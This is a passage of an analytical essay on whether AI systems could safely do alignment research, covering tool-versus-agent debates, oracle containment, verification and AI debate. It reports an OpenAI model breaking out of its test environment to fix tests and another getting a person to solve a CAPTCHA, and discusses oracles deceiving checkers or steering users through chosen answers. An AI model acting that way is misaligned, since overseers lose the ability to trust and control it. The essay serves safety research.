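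The 2008 claim therefore doesn't apply to lemmas or lists of flaws. Yudkowsky could answer that no amount of such help would produce a Friendly AI unless people know how to put it together, and his remarks in 2013 point that way. He said that a Friendly design leaves many places where its makers can use whatever works, but he was much more pessimistic about adding Friendliness at the end to a powerful system that somebody had assembled from whatever worked. Steinhardt saw more of a continuum, in which more technical work on safety would let people add Friendliness later in the process.

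### What to solve before delegating

By 2014 MIRI had a more modest version of the claim. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expected machines smarter than people to do much of the work toward great intelligence, and limited their agenda to problems that people could not safely hand over. They gave computer vision as an example of a problem that could be handed over. A capable automated engineer could contribute to it even if its own eyesight was poor at first, and almost any goal would give it a reason to see better. Amodei had asked about a similar case in 2013, and Yudkowsky had said he would basically be happy to put a well-understood, statistically trained vision system inside a Friendly AI.

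Soares and Fallenstein's example of a problem people should keep rather than delegate is error tolerance, the design of an AI that lets its programmers find and correct their mistakes. They argue that no AI problem, including this one, is safe to delegate to a highly intelligent agent with an incentive to deceive its programmers. Taken literally, this rules out delegating computer vision too. Whether people can delegate a problem therefore depends at least as much on the machine as on the problem, and the vision example works because the machine's interests happen to match theirs.

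Soares and Fallenstein also argue that people shouldn't delegate a crucial task, even to an honest machine, until they understand exactly what the task is. Probability theory describes ideal reasoning under uncertainty, so people might be able to set a machine to find better and better approximations to it. If they had asked for good ways to revise their confidence in a claim before anyone had developed probability theory, they could hardly have said what would count as a good answer.

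The agenda also allows that early smarter-than-human systems could design safer successors, if people have enough reason to trust the systems' research. People would first have to learn how to build a minimal reliable system, and could leave much of the rest to it. This is a much weaker requirement than solving the whole Friendly AI problem, and much easier to defend.

A year later, in *MIRI's Approach*, Soares justified the same test with his remark about unreliable reasoners and reliable reasoning. If unreliability were the only problem, the remark would also count against his own plan, in which people, who are unreliable reasoners too, design the first reliable machine. Mathematicians constantly make mistakes but still produce dependable theorems because their colleagues catch the mistakes. Soares's argument therefore depends on errors that colleagues would not catch, either because the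 errors are too subtle or because the machine has a reason to conceal them.

To find the problems that people should solve themselves, he asked what they would still be unable to do if the challenge were far simpler. His example is a computer the size of Jupiter that has to make as much diamond as possible. With that much computing power, programmers would know in principle how to make it score well with an indestructible box that grades its answers. The computer would try every hypothesis about the box up to some length, discard those that didn't fit, and choose answers that the remaining ones predicted would score well. But the programmers would not know how to make it find the carbon atoms bonded to four others in its own model of the world, or how to keep the goal the same after it discovers that atoms consist of smaller particles.

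One of the commenters, Jacob Cannell, suspected that even the diamond problem was FAI-complete. He argued that "diamond" is a pattern in a human mind, and that a programmer would have to transfer a large part of that mind's picture of the world to the machine. If he was right, some FAI-complete tasks have nothing to do with ethics, and part of what makes them hard is teaching human concepts to a machine. Language models have since learned many human concepts from text, including diamond. An oracle built today would therefore start with much of the knowledge that Yudkowsky's question requires, but that doesn't settle what it would do with that knowledge.

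### Theory or experiment

Cannell also objected to putting theory first. He suggested testing for safety long before superintelligence, say on a population of 100 childlike AIs, and letting the safest designs multiply as the population grew more intelligent. He wanted to raise the AIs in simulated worlds where they would not know they had makers. He thought AI was becoming like computer graphics, where engineers combine approximations too complicated to prove much about and judge them by their results.

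Soares answered by pointing to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from hand-written rules. Their builders could also have said that the world was too messy for anything better, but Judea Pearl and others then found a general way to represent cause and probability, which made a whole class of improvised methods obsolete. Cannell replied that Pearl's methods had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now displacing those systems nearly everywhere.

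Another commenter argued that good behaviour in tests might mean little, because behaving well is a sensible policy for many different goals as long as an AI depends on people. Further trials are therefore not independent evidence. Making a related point to Steinhardt, Yudkowsky had said he would trust the next draw from a barrel after 1,000 independent draws without a failure, but that an AI that becomes superintelligent is no longer drawing from the same barrel. The commenter added that new abilities bring new options. A weak AI that wants stamps can only buy them, but once it is more capable it might steal money for them or print its own, and its early purchases wouldn't reveal which it would choose. Cannell thought that good enough simulations could cover the situations that mattered. His critics doubted that a simulation could be rich enough for a mind cleverer than its makers.

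Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a longer assessment of MIRI's theoretical research in 2017. He shared much of MIRI's outlook, agreeing that some design mistakes could be catastrophic and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they didn't understand what it was doing well enough to be confident in it. Yet he gave only about a 10 percent chance that MIRI's theory of reasoning and decision-making, even once mature, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI. He raised this to about 20 percent if he assumed that researchers did little other alignment work.

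Dewey doubted that the theory would fit the machines people would build, especially if these resembled the machine learning of his day. He also noticed that few AI researchers had taken it up, and that those who hadn't included some he considered thoughtful about the risks. Training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of seemed more promising to him. If this left important problems undiscovered, he expected at least some of them to cause failures in earlier systems, where researchers looking for them could learn from them. He accepted that other failures might appear only in very capable machines. He still favoured funding some of MIRI's work, partly because hardly anyone else would do it.

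Even if Dewey is right about all of this, that does not refute the delegation test. People may have to solve some problem before they hand alignment research to a machine, and MIRI may have picked the wrong one. So far Dewey seems to have been right about what the machines would be like, since the leading systems are large neural networks. In 2015 a commenter on Soares's post wrote that nobody sincerely believed deep neural networks were about to produce superintelligent AI. In 2025 another reader called that remark "deeply ironic".

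In his reply to Dewey, Soares said he did not expect a serious design flaw to end in catastrophe most of the time. He thought a careful project would more likely fail to build a general AI, or see clearly that its AI was misaligned and be unable to correct it in a reasonable time. A project with a powerful, misaligned AI and very little time would be strongly tempted to ask the AI to solve the alignment problem.

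## Could a tool without goals do the research?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, one without goals. He argued that such an AI could help so much with the theory of Friendly AI that it would make all earlier work on the subject "moot". If he was right, people could ask an AI how to solve alignment without having solved it first.

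### Calculating without acting

Karnofsky's case for tools began with his distrust of theory. He imagined a group that designs a very powerful agent, believes it has an airtight argument that the agent's goals are Friendly, and has 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people check that argument. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the group then switched the agent on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He wanted a machine whose ideas people could test before acting on them.

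Google Maps already worked like this. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again, and the program gains nothing by tricking anyone. In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely effects and some alternatives. He thought programmers could nearly always leave out the instruction to act. Even Watson, the IBM program that had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could list its best answers with their scores.

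A tool that worked on alignment would let researchers follow its reasoning without fearing that it would mislead them on purpose. They could also use it to test a set of goals before giving them to an agent.

Karnofsky had heard three objections to this. Some people expected a general AI to come from a program that rewrites itself, and thought such a program would inevitably be an agent. He replied that people could let a tool improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and end up with a better tool. Others feared a tool would do something dangerous to collect data, but he pictured one that works with the data it has and only suggests how to get more. The last objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway, to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky agreed that this might happen, but doubted anyone so reckless would bother with Friendliness theory. He thought the world would need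 security measures against such people.

### Six lines of code

A year earlier, Karnofsky had sketched the tool for Tallinn as pseudocode, an outline of a program that isn't detailed enough to run. The emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn keep returning to it. With its parts renamed in plain words, it looks like this:

```
score = rule_for_what_the_user_wants(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
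    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) is the highest so far:
        remember this action
report(remembered action)
```

Suppose a mayor asks the program how to shorten commutes. The first line turns the request into a rule for scoring outcomes, such as the minutes an average commuter saves. Karnofsky assumed that this part would interpret the request about as well as a person would. The second line goes through a fixed list of actions, say a bus lane and a wider bridge, and the third predicts the result of each from a fixed body of data, too large for any person to take in. If the bus lane would save four minutes and the bridge six, the fourth and fifth lines select the bridge. The last line shows the mayor this plan, broken into parts, with forecasts for different dates and assumptions. The program then stops without carrying out the plan.

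Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step had to do anything existing people and computers couldn't. When he asked Tallinn which step worried him, Tallinn picked that one. They had defined the tool as a general AI, so this one function had to contain nearly all of its intelligence, and Tallinn called it "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. As a test, he suggested asking anyone who believed they had a safe design what guarantees that the machine's efforts to answer an extremely hard question, such as a famous open problem in mathematics, would have no harmful side effects.

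Karnofsky answered that considering an action means estimating its consequences without performing it, as people do in their heads all the time. He expected researchers to work out how the human brain makes predictions and then run the same procedure on better hardware as an ordinary calculation.

Tallinn suspected that the tool was either too weak in some crucial respect to count as general, or was actually an oracle. In June 2011 he tried to sum up their disagreement as he understood it. Karnofsky, he wrote, was at least 99 percent sure that, barring some other disaster, the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Karnofsky said he would have put it differently but that this was close enough. Tallinn put the probability that all three were true at less than 10 percent, and probably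 less than 1 percent after weighing the other evidence.

### What the sketch leaves out

Yudkowsky complains in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the pseudocode takes everything difficult for granted. He calls four of its components "magical", meaning only that nobody has explained how they work. The tool has to understand what the user wants, model the world well enough to predict it, find good plans without trying every possible one, and explain its choice to the user.

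The problem is easiest to see in the loop through all possible actions. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. A programmer would more likely use something like A* search, which estimates the distance still to go and extends the most promising partial routes first. Faster versions of A* don't guarantee the best route, only one within a known factor of it. For a problem like curing a disease there is no such guarantee, so the plan a tool recommends depends partly on which ideas its search happens to find easily, and two tools with the same scoring rule could recommend quite different plans.

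Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can work out exactly what a given sequence of turns will do, and everyone agrees on the goal, so neither prediction nor the user's wishes cause trouble. But there are 18 possible turns at each step, which makes about 10^25 sequences of 20 turns. A computer that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 400 million years to try them all. By Yudkowsky's account, researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer.

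They did this by studying the structure of the puzzle, inventing a new method and running it on a cluster of computers, not by planning moves the way people normally do, only faster. Yudkowsky concludes that to improve on the best human solutions, a tool must be able to do original computer science research and write its own programs.

This is a strong objection to Karnofsky's hope that researchers could copy one prediction procedure from the brain and speed it up. It is weaker evidence that a tool would be dangerous, since the program that solved the Cube only solved Cubes. But it makes calculating harder to separate from acting. A research tool would write programs, run them, look at the results and decide what to try next, all before it displayed anything, so a person who approved the final plan would not have approved any of those steps. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, one reader similarly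 described a system that runs its own internal experiments as both more effective and potentially riskier than a chess program with a fixed way of searching.

Karnofsky had also suggested to Tallinn that an AI specialised in philosophy might quickly overtake the institute's work. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine would be FAI-complete, since people could ask it which AI to build. He didn't call it impossible, because human philosophers do make progress, but he couldn't see how anyone could write a program and know that it would solve a whole philosophical puzzle unless they already had the solution. By contrast, the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, didn't know what moves it would make, but they understood exactly what kind of work it was doing to find them.

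Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had given no such reason for treating alignment differently from chess. Philosophers don't agree on what would count as solving most of their problems, while the rules of chess define winning. Still, the argument is about programs that people design step by step. Today's language models have learned to write passable philosophy from examples, without anyone specifying how to do it. This avoids the obstacle Yudkowsky described, but the models' makers don't understand what they are doing the way Deep Blue's programmers understood their program.

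### The case for specialists

In much of his reply, Yudkowsky argued that the institute's work would still be useful if tools turned out to be the best approach, because tools and agents would be far more alike on the inside than on the outside. Both would need, for instance, a model of the world and some way to find the user within it. He compared Karnofsky to someone who thinks that an expert in selling oranges can't help a company that sells bananas. A reader's summary, which Yudkowsky approved, begins with this point about skills and then covers the difficulties of tools.

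This reasonably answers the charge that a tool would make the institute's work moot, but a tool could require the same expertise as an agent and still be much safer. Yudkowsky conceded that a tool might be the right solution, and objected only to the idea that it was obviously right. He thought it unlikely, though not impossible, that people could build a superhuman tool that didn't improve itself. If they did, they could avoid the problems of self-modification. He also wrote that he had thought a good deal about what people gain when a human has to approve an AI's suggestions, but hadn't got far in stating it precisely. Since approval is what separates Karnofsky's tool from an agent, this left the main safety question open.

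In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make his proposal more precise. He based it on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, and supposed that someone had found an efficient approximation to it. The program would compute its best policy, print it, and answer people's questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more of the process only after doing this many times.

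Yudkowsky replied that AIXI couldn't represent the kind of goal Karnofsky had in mind. It predicts the signals it will receive by combining an enormous range of programs, each of which may model the world differently. People can tell it to maximize some feature of those signals, but not something in the outside world, a difficulty Soares later illustrated with the example of maximizing diamonds.

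Karnofsky accepted that this sounded hard but thought ordinary software had dealt with similar difficulties many times. Google Maps also has limited inputs and does calculations that he couldn't read, yet it makes good predictions about real roads and displays them clearly. Yudkowsky offered a counterexample, the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar competition. It blended 107 algorithms, and finding out why it produced any particular output would be considerably harder. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations. He asked for examples of software that people had needed to prove safe before running it, and another reader suggested cryptography and the Space Shuttle's navigation system.

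### Plans that nobody stops

Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, considered what plans a superintelligent tool might list if someone asked it how to prevent human suffering. Killing everyone would work, and so would curing every disease. An agent might choose to kill everyone, while the user of a tool would see both plans and choose the cures. But a real plan would be a set of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician or typing a long series of commands, with no label stating its outcome. The user would depend on the tool's summary to know what the steps would lead to.

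Armstrong thought writing a good summary was nearly the whole problem. If the tool looks for summaries that people will later agree were good, it may favour a plan that alters people's minds until they agree. People can't compare several summaries and pick the best, because they don't know what plans the summaries describe.

He also had an argument that doesn't require a bad summary. An agent could carry out a plan to kill people one at a time. If a tool proposed the same plan, people would become suspicious after a couple of deaths and stop, so the plan wouldn't achieve its goal and the tool wouldn't recommend it. For the same reason, the tool is more likely to recommend plans that people won't want to stop until it is too late. Suppose one plan is worth 100 if people finish it, but there is a 90 percent chance that they will abandon it and get nothing. Another is worth 60 and nobody will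 abandon it. The expected values are 10 and 60, so the tool recommends the second, whether people would go along with it because it is good or because they don't notice what is wrong with it.

Whether this applies to Karnofsky's program depends on what the third line predicts. If it predicts what would happen if people followed a plan to the end, plans wouldn't score higher for winning people over, but the forecasts would be unrealistic, since the tool would value the first plan at 100. If it predicts what would happen once people had seen the plan, the forecasts would be more realistic, but people's reactions would affect the score. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed the same ambiguity and thought that switching from an agent to a tool wouldn't remove it.

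Armstrong judged a tool slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much", and preferred to work on oracles. He had in mind a superintelligent tool whose reasoning was hidden, whereas one of his readers suspected that Karnofsky had imagined a weaker one that people could understand. In a 2014 follow-up, *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong pointed out that the best plans make good use of the user's resources, and that the AI itself is one of the most powerful of these. A tool with no desire for influence could therefore keep recommending plans that give it more to do. The user can refuse, but would have to give up the plan the tool ranks highest.

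### The pressure to remove the human

Karnofsky had told Tallinn that connecting Google Maps to a car, so that the car drove the route itself, was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Yudkowsky thought this misjudged how people use software. People only notice the programs that consult them, but computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without asking permission, and trading programs place orders far too fast for anyone to approve them.

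Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, developed this into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Part of it is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only some of its steps get faster. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the total time and the machine's share becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

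If a person takes up half the time in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast machine can at most double the speed. The person's share of the time also grows as the machine gets faster. If an AI needs ten hours for a piece of work and a person needs one hour to check it, checking takes 9 percent of the total time. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes in six minutes, and checking takes 91 percent.

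Branwen thinks people will also contribute less to the quality of the decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Later they mainly chose between moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, players were increasingly winning because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

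Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, not just faster. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think or which experiment to run next will often learn more from the same effort. In medicine, for example, researchers who check results as they come in often need only a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would require. He also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except report.

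The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help, and it leaves open how much better the agent would be. Someone who wants help with alignment only needs a machine that is good enough, and might accept slower progress in return for safety. The economic argument is a bigger problem for them, because others may build agents before the tool has produced anything useful. Karnofsky's answer, that reckless people would ignore Friendliness theory too, doesn't give the cautious group any more time.

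*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, tries to estimate the size of this incentive. Its model compares a world in which AI only assists people with one in which AI agents can replace them entirely, from 2025 to 2045. The economy with agents grows faster by 3.8 percentage points a year on average, and by 2.6 points in the median simulation. A steady gap of 2.6 points would make that economy about two-thirds larger after 20 years. In Sytsma's simulations it ends up three to four times larger on average, probably because growth explodes in some of them. The result is partly built into the model, because the number of people limits growth only in the world without agents. Sytsma also assumes that alignment is already solved, so the model measures how tempting agents would be if they were safe.

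Branwen also found a problem with Karnofsky's favourite example, Google Maps. It gives each driver a good route, but when many drivers follow its advice, they change the traffic, and everyone's journey can take longer. The software can cause this without a goal or an instruction to act, because drivers act on its advice.

### What developers built

The first widely useful general AIs looked more like Karnofsky's tools than the agents MIRI had warned about. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned only to predict text, but it could translate, summarise and write simple programs. It did nothing between requests, and a person decided what to do with each answer. People who had expected such general ability to require strong goals had reason to be surprised.

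Karnofsky was wrong about how such a system would come about, though. In 2011 he had told Tallinn that trial and error could produce a superhuman chess player but probably not a general AI. He thought people would first have to understand what general intelligence consists of. Developers instead trained huge networks without this understanding, and these networks have no separate list of actions and scores for a user to inspect. His claim about safety had relied on tools being transparent. Yudkowsky came closer on this point. In the comments under his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, he had written that programs don't naturally become understandable, and had guessed that keeping parts of an AI understandable might be 30 percent of the trouble in his own plans.

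Text predictors also turned out to be easy to make into agents. Branwen had thought the danger of agent-like planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents. To predict what a determined person would write next, a model has to produce something like that person's plans. A developer can then connect the model to a program very similar to Tallinn's "master" program that also gives the model the result of each step before requesting the next. The coding agents that companies sold in 2025 and 2026 use this kind of loop to edit files, run commands and correct their own errors, and users can let them take many steps without approving each one. Developers also train models specifically for this work.

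Yudkowsky and Soares don't see this as only a business decision. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, even if people want a docile tool. The page mentions OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

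In these cases, models did pursue goals by routes that nobody had suggested. But the testers had given the models those goals and connected them to software that carried out what they wrote. So the cases are better evidence that agents are hard to control than they are for the claim that leaving out the instruction to act makes little difference.

Karnofsky therefore seems to have been right that a general AI could work as a tool, but wrong that people would be content to leave it as one. In alignment research, a model that only answers questions can be a real help without strong goals of its own, for example by suggesting an experiment or finding an error in a proof. The Rubik's Cube example shows why researchers want more than that. Much of research is trying something and then deciding what to do next, and a person who has to approve every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process.

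### Karnofsky's change of mind

Within a few years, Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI risk, which he listed first in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He recalled once wondering why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about alignment. He had guessed that they had good reasons they hadn't bothered to explain, and the difference between tools and agents had seemed a strong candidate. After getting to know AI researchers better and seeing how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he no longer believed this, and thought instead that no mainstream academic field was responsible for the question. This removes the presumed agreement of experts as a reason to believe that tools would solve the problem, but it doesn't show that an AI that only displays its plans is at least as dangerous as one that carries them out.

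Karnofsky later came to think that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, he argued that AIs of human ability could have enormous influence if the world's computers ran tens or hundreds of billions of them. He has since joined Anthropic. In a more recent 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he listed 39 projects he would like to see and said that safety work, which had been mostly theoretical for years, now offered plenty of concrete tasks with clear goals. This is roughly the shift from theory to experiment he had hoped for in 2012, although the systems people now experiment on include agents.

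In late 2022 Karnofsky returned to the question of using AI for alignment research, this time with Soares. His summary of their exchange, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, was one both men found reasonably accurate. Soares believed there were deep reasons why training an AI to do research that makes a real difference, including alignment research, would be dangerous. He objected to the training itself, so his objection would apply even if the finished AI only displayed its results.

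## Could people check the answer?

Premise 3 is that people could not verify an AI's solution to the alignment problem. In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky gave two cases in which seeing a tool's plan before acting on it would not be enough.

### Answers people must take on faith

In one example, Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why. The full reason is a tree of billions of continuations, far too large for anyone to read. The other example is a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein. The protein works only if it folds into the right shape.

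People can check Deep Blue's chess advice or a predicted protein structure by testing it, even though they can't follow the reasoning behind either. A player who takes Deep Blue's advice for a hundred games will learn whether it is any good, and a laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape. This is largely how biologists came to trust AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. In a 2020 competition, many of its predictions closely matched structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

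Alignment is different because a failed trial may do far more harm. A protein that misfolds in a test tube harms nobody, but trying out a design for a superintelligence requires running one. People can test the design on weaker systems first, but then they have to assume that the results will carry over. Cannell and his critics disagreed about that assumption. Yudkowsky's two examples therefore don't establish premise 3 by themselves. The premise is plausible only for answers that people can't follow and can't safely test.

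Yudkowsky expected someone to suggest giving the machine a higher score for plans people understand. He thought this would cause other problems, and borrowed an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The answer was easy to understand and came true, and it got rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers score the outcome instead of the patient's understanding, the machine may tell the patient something false because believing it leads to a better outcome. In practice, designers can only measure whether people feel they understand a plan, so they would also reward plans that are merely persuasive. Armstrong's tool had the same problem with its summaries.

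### Hard to find, easy to check

Bostrom was more hopeful in *Superintelligence*. He argued that even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful if people asked it questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. His example was a mathematical proof, which may take great insight to discover but can be checked by a simple mechanical procedure. Similarly, finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two primes with a thousand digits each. Recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking them takes a split second, and internet security depends on this difference.

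Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives more everyday examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost none to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but anyone can quickly see whether it works.

A sudoku solution is easy to check, and so are the factors of a number, which take a single multiplication. A website is harder to check. Anyone can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site ever leaks a password, because that depends on every request an attacker might send. A claim that an AI is safe is more like a claim that a website never leaks passwords, since one failure refutes it but no number of successes proves it.

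Checking can even be harder than producing. A programmer can easily write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. The author of a program can stick to methods they understand, while a checker has to assess whatever program they are given. People could reduce this disadvantage by rejecting any AI design they don't fully understand, but they would also reject some good designs and might have none left.

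Bostrom also considered answers that people can check only with great effort. People could check a random sample and, if every answer in it is right, be confident that most of the rest are right too. For example, if 5 percent of an oracle's answers are false, 60 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false answer. Bostrom saw that this doesn't work for answers people can't check at all, since a dishonest oracle could answer truthfully whenever it expected that someone could catch a lie.

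Bostrom also suggested building several oracles that can't communicate and accepting an answer only if they all give it. Oracles that lie could give many different answers, while truthful ones would agree. His other suggestion was to show an oracle an allegedly safe AI design and ask it to explain any serious flaw in twenty words or less. A short answer leaves little room for manipulation, though he warned against asking too many such questions. However, oracles trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and an oracle's failure to report a flaw is only weak evidence that the design is safe.

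### What an imperfect checker lets through

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 designs for a safe superintelligence and 10 of them are sound. The people who check them pass every sound design and only 5 percent of the flawed ones. They therefore pass the 10 sound designs and about 50 of the 990 flawed ones, so only about 17 percent of the designs they pass are sound.

A second team that makes independent errors at the same rate would pass only two or three of those 50 flawed designs, and about 80 percent of the designs that passed both teams would be sound. A third team would raise that to nearly 99 percent. Science copes with fallible reviewers in roughly this way, which is a good reason not to reject AI help just because people make mistakes.

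But the calculation assumes that the flaws in the AI's designs are unrelated to what the checkers can see. If the AI can pick out flawed designs that will pass, it can submit only those, and every design that people accept could be unsound. A second team helps only if the AI can't find a flaw that both teams miss. The AI doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen. If developers reward it for designs that pass, training selects for whatever gets past the checkers, including flaws they can't see.

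So premise 3 seems too strong if it means people can't usefully check alignment work. It is much more plausible if it means checks that catch honest mistakes may fail once a capable system optimizes against them.

### A machine that only proves theorems

One way to avoid fallible checkers is to accept only answers that a simple program can verify. *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents a dialogue between an optimist and a critic that ends with this design. The page is from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained his ideas about alignment.

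The optimist first proposes an AI that only answers questions, then tightens the restrictions each time the critic objects. She puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, runs it inside three layers of simulation, and tells it nothing about its hardware or people. Then she limits its output to a few bits, released at a fixed time so it can't signal through timing. She would use those bits to ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world safely through the development of AI. The critic replies that the AI might answer in a way that helps some future hostile AI, and that nobody could tell.

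Finally, the optimist gives up on questions about policy and proposes that people choose a theorem in advance for the AI to try to prove from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the standard foundation for most of mathematics. A separate program will check the proof and output 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and thermite will then destroy the checker. People never see the proof. The critic agrees that this might be safe but says it is useless.

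The optimist would like to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is provable. The critic asks how that would save the world. He says MIRI almost never knows exactly which theorem it wants to prove, because most of its work is finding the right theorems. An oracle that reports whether a statement is provable would put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's field only perhaps a week or a month ahead. An AI that could also suggest theorems would be more useful, but it could steer people towards an AI design with a hidden trap.

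In *The NP genie*, Aaronson poses the same problem as a variation on the old game of deciding what to ask an all-knowing genie. His genies know more than anything people have ever met, but computer scientists can state the limits of their powers exactly.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* describes a filter that reports only whether an AI found a valid solution, always after exactly ten minutes. People could still use it to get a whole proof, one bit at a time. They first ask whether a certain theorem has a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the answer is yes. Then they ask whether a proof of that length exists whose first bit is 0, and find the remaining bits the same way. For a proof of 10,000 bits, finding the bits would take about 70 days.

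If the AI always answers when it can, the questions alone determine which proof people receive. But the filter can only confirm a yes, so an AI that pretends not to find a solution can steer people from one valid proof to another, one bit at a time. A commenter on the Arbital page makes a similar point about an oracle that sometimes declines to answer. The method therefore still needs an AI with a reason to try its best.

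Proof assistants such as Lean now do the work of Arbital's checker, except that people can also read the proofs. Someone writes a theorem in Lean's formal language, a person or an AI supplies the proof, and a small core program checks every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or why. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to solve three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated them by hand. Developers have since moved on to harder work, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) names new mathematical research as one of the tasks they train AI systems to do.

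This is the clearest exception to premise 3. People can accept a result they could never have found themselves, from a system they don't trust, as long as the core program works and the formal statement means what they think it means. The second condition can easily fail, as it can with lemmas. Suppose engineers ask for a proof that every controller of a certain type keeps a reactor below 500 degrees, but their definition of the type contradicts itself. No controller fits the definition, so the theorem is trivially true. Lean will accept a proof of it, but the engineers will learn nothing about their reactor.

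The critic's claim that the oracle is useless also depends on a high standard. He wants the oracle to protect the world from other AIs, and compares it with an AI that could do this by acting on its own. If the oracle only has to help with research, a theorem prover is useful whenever researchers have a theorem to prove, though MIRI seldom had one.

### Questions without an agreed test

Some parts of alignment may never be mathematically provable. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, the computer engineer Wei Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions they have no other established method for answering. Once they find a method, as they did for motion and probability, they usually stop calling the subject philosophy. Dai expects that a powerful AI, or a civilization of people and AIs, would waste an astronomical amount of value if it followed wrong philosophical ideas.

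Alignment raises several questions of this kind. For example, people want different things when they are tired, better informed or under social pressure, and an AI that serves them has to give some of these wishes more weight than others. If the AI proposes a theory of how to do that, its users can check the theory for contradictions and compare it with their own judgments in familiar cases. But if the two disagree, either the theory or the judgments may be wrong, and the users can't find out which by experiment.

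The problem Dai raises, unlike Yudkowsky's objection to an AI philosopher, remains even if someone has trained the program from examples, because people still wouldn't know whether its answers were right. People understand fairly well why scientific methods work, but they have no comparable explanation of what makes a philosophical argument good. Dai hopes people can find one, and calls this "solving metaphilosophy".

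Philosophy may have no correct method, and people may only work out the consequences of their own dispositions. Asking an AI would hardly be safer in that case, since people could be adopting the dispositions that its training happened to produce. A better reply to Dai is that early alignment research may not need final answers to philosophical questions. For example, whether a model hides its mistakes is mostly a question of fact.

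However, training may make the imbalance worse. Wei thinks verification has become so important because reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, now works on a wide range of tasks. Developers can automatically reward correct proofs and working code, but in philosophy they can mostly just reward what somebody finds convincing. If so, AI systems will become much better at producing powerful technology than at judging how people should use it.

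### Two AIs and a judge

The most developed reply to premise 3 is to have a second AI help check the answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for two AI systems of equal ability. Both see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That system wins and the other loses. Developers train both systems by having copies of the same model play each other, and the trained model can later answer questions without a debate.

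In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if both players are strong, their choice of that line is evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a Go champion's move can still see who wins the game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also treats two-player games as debates about who would win them.

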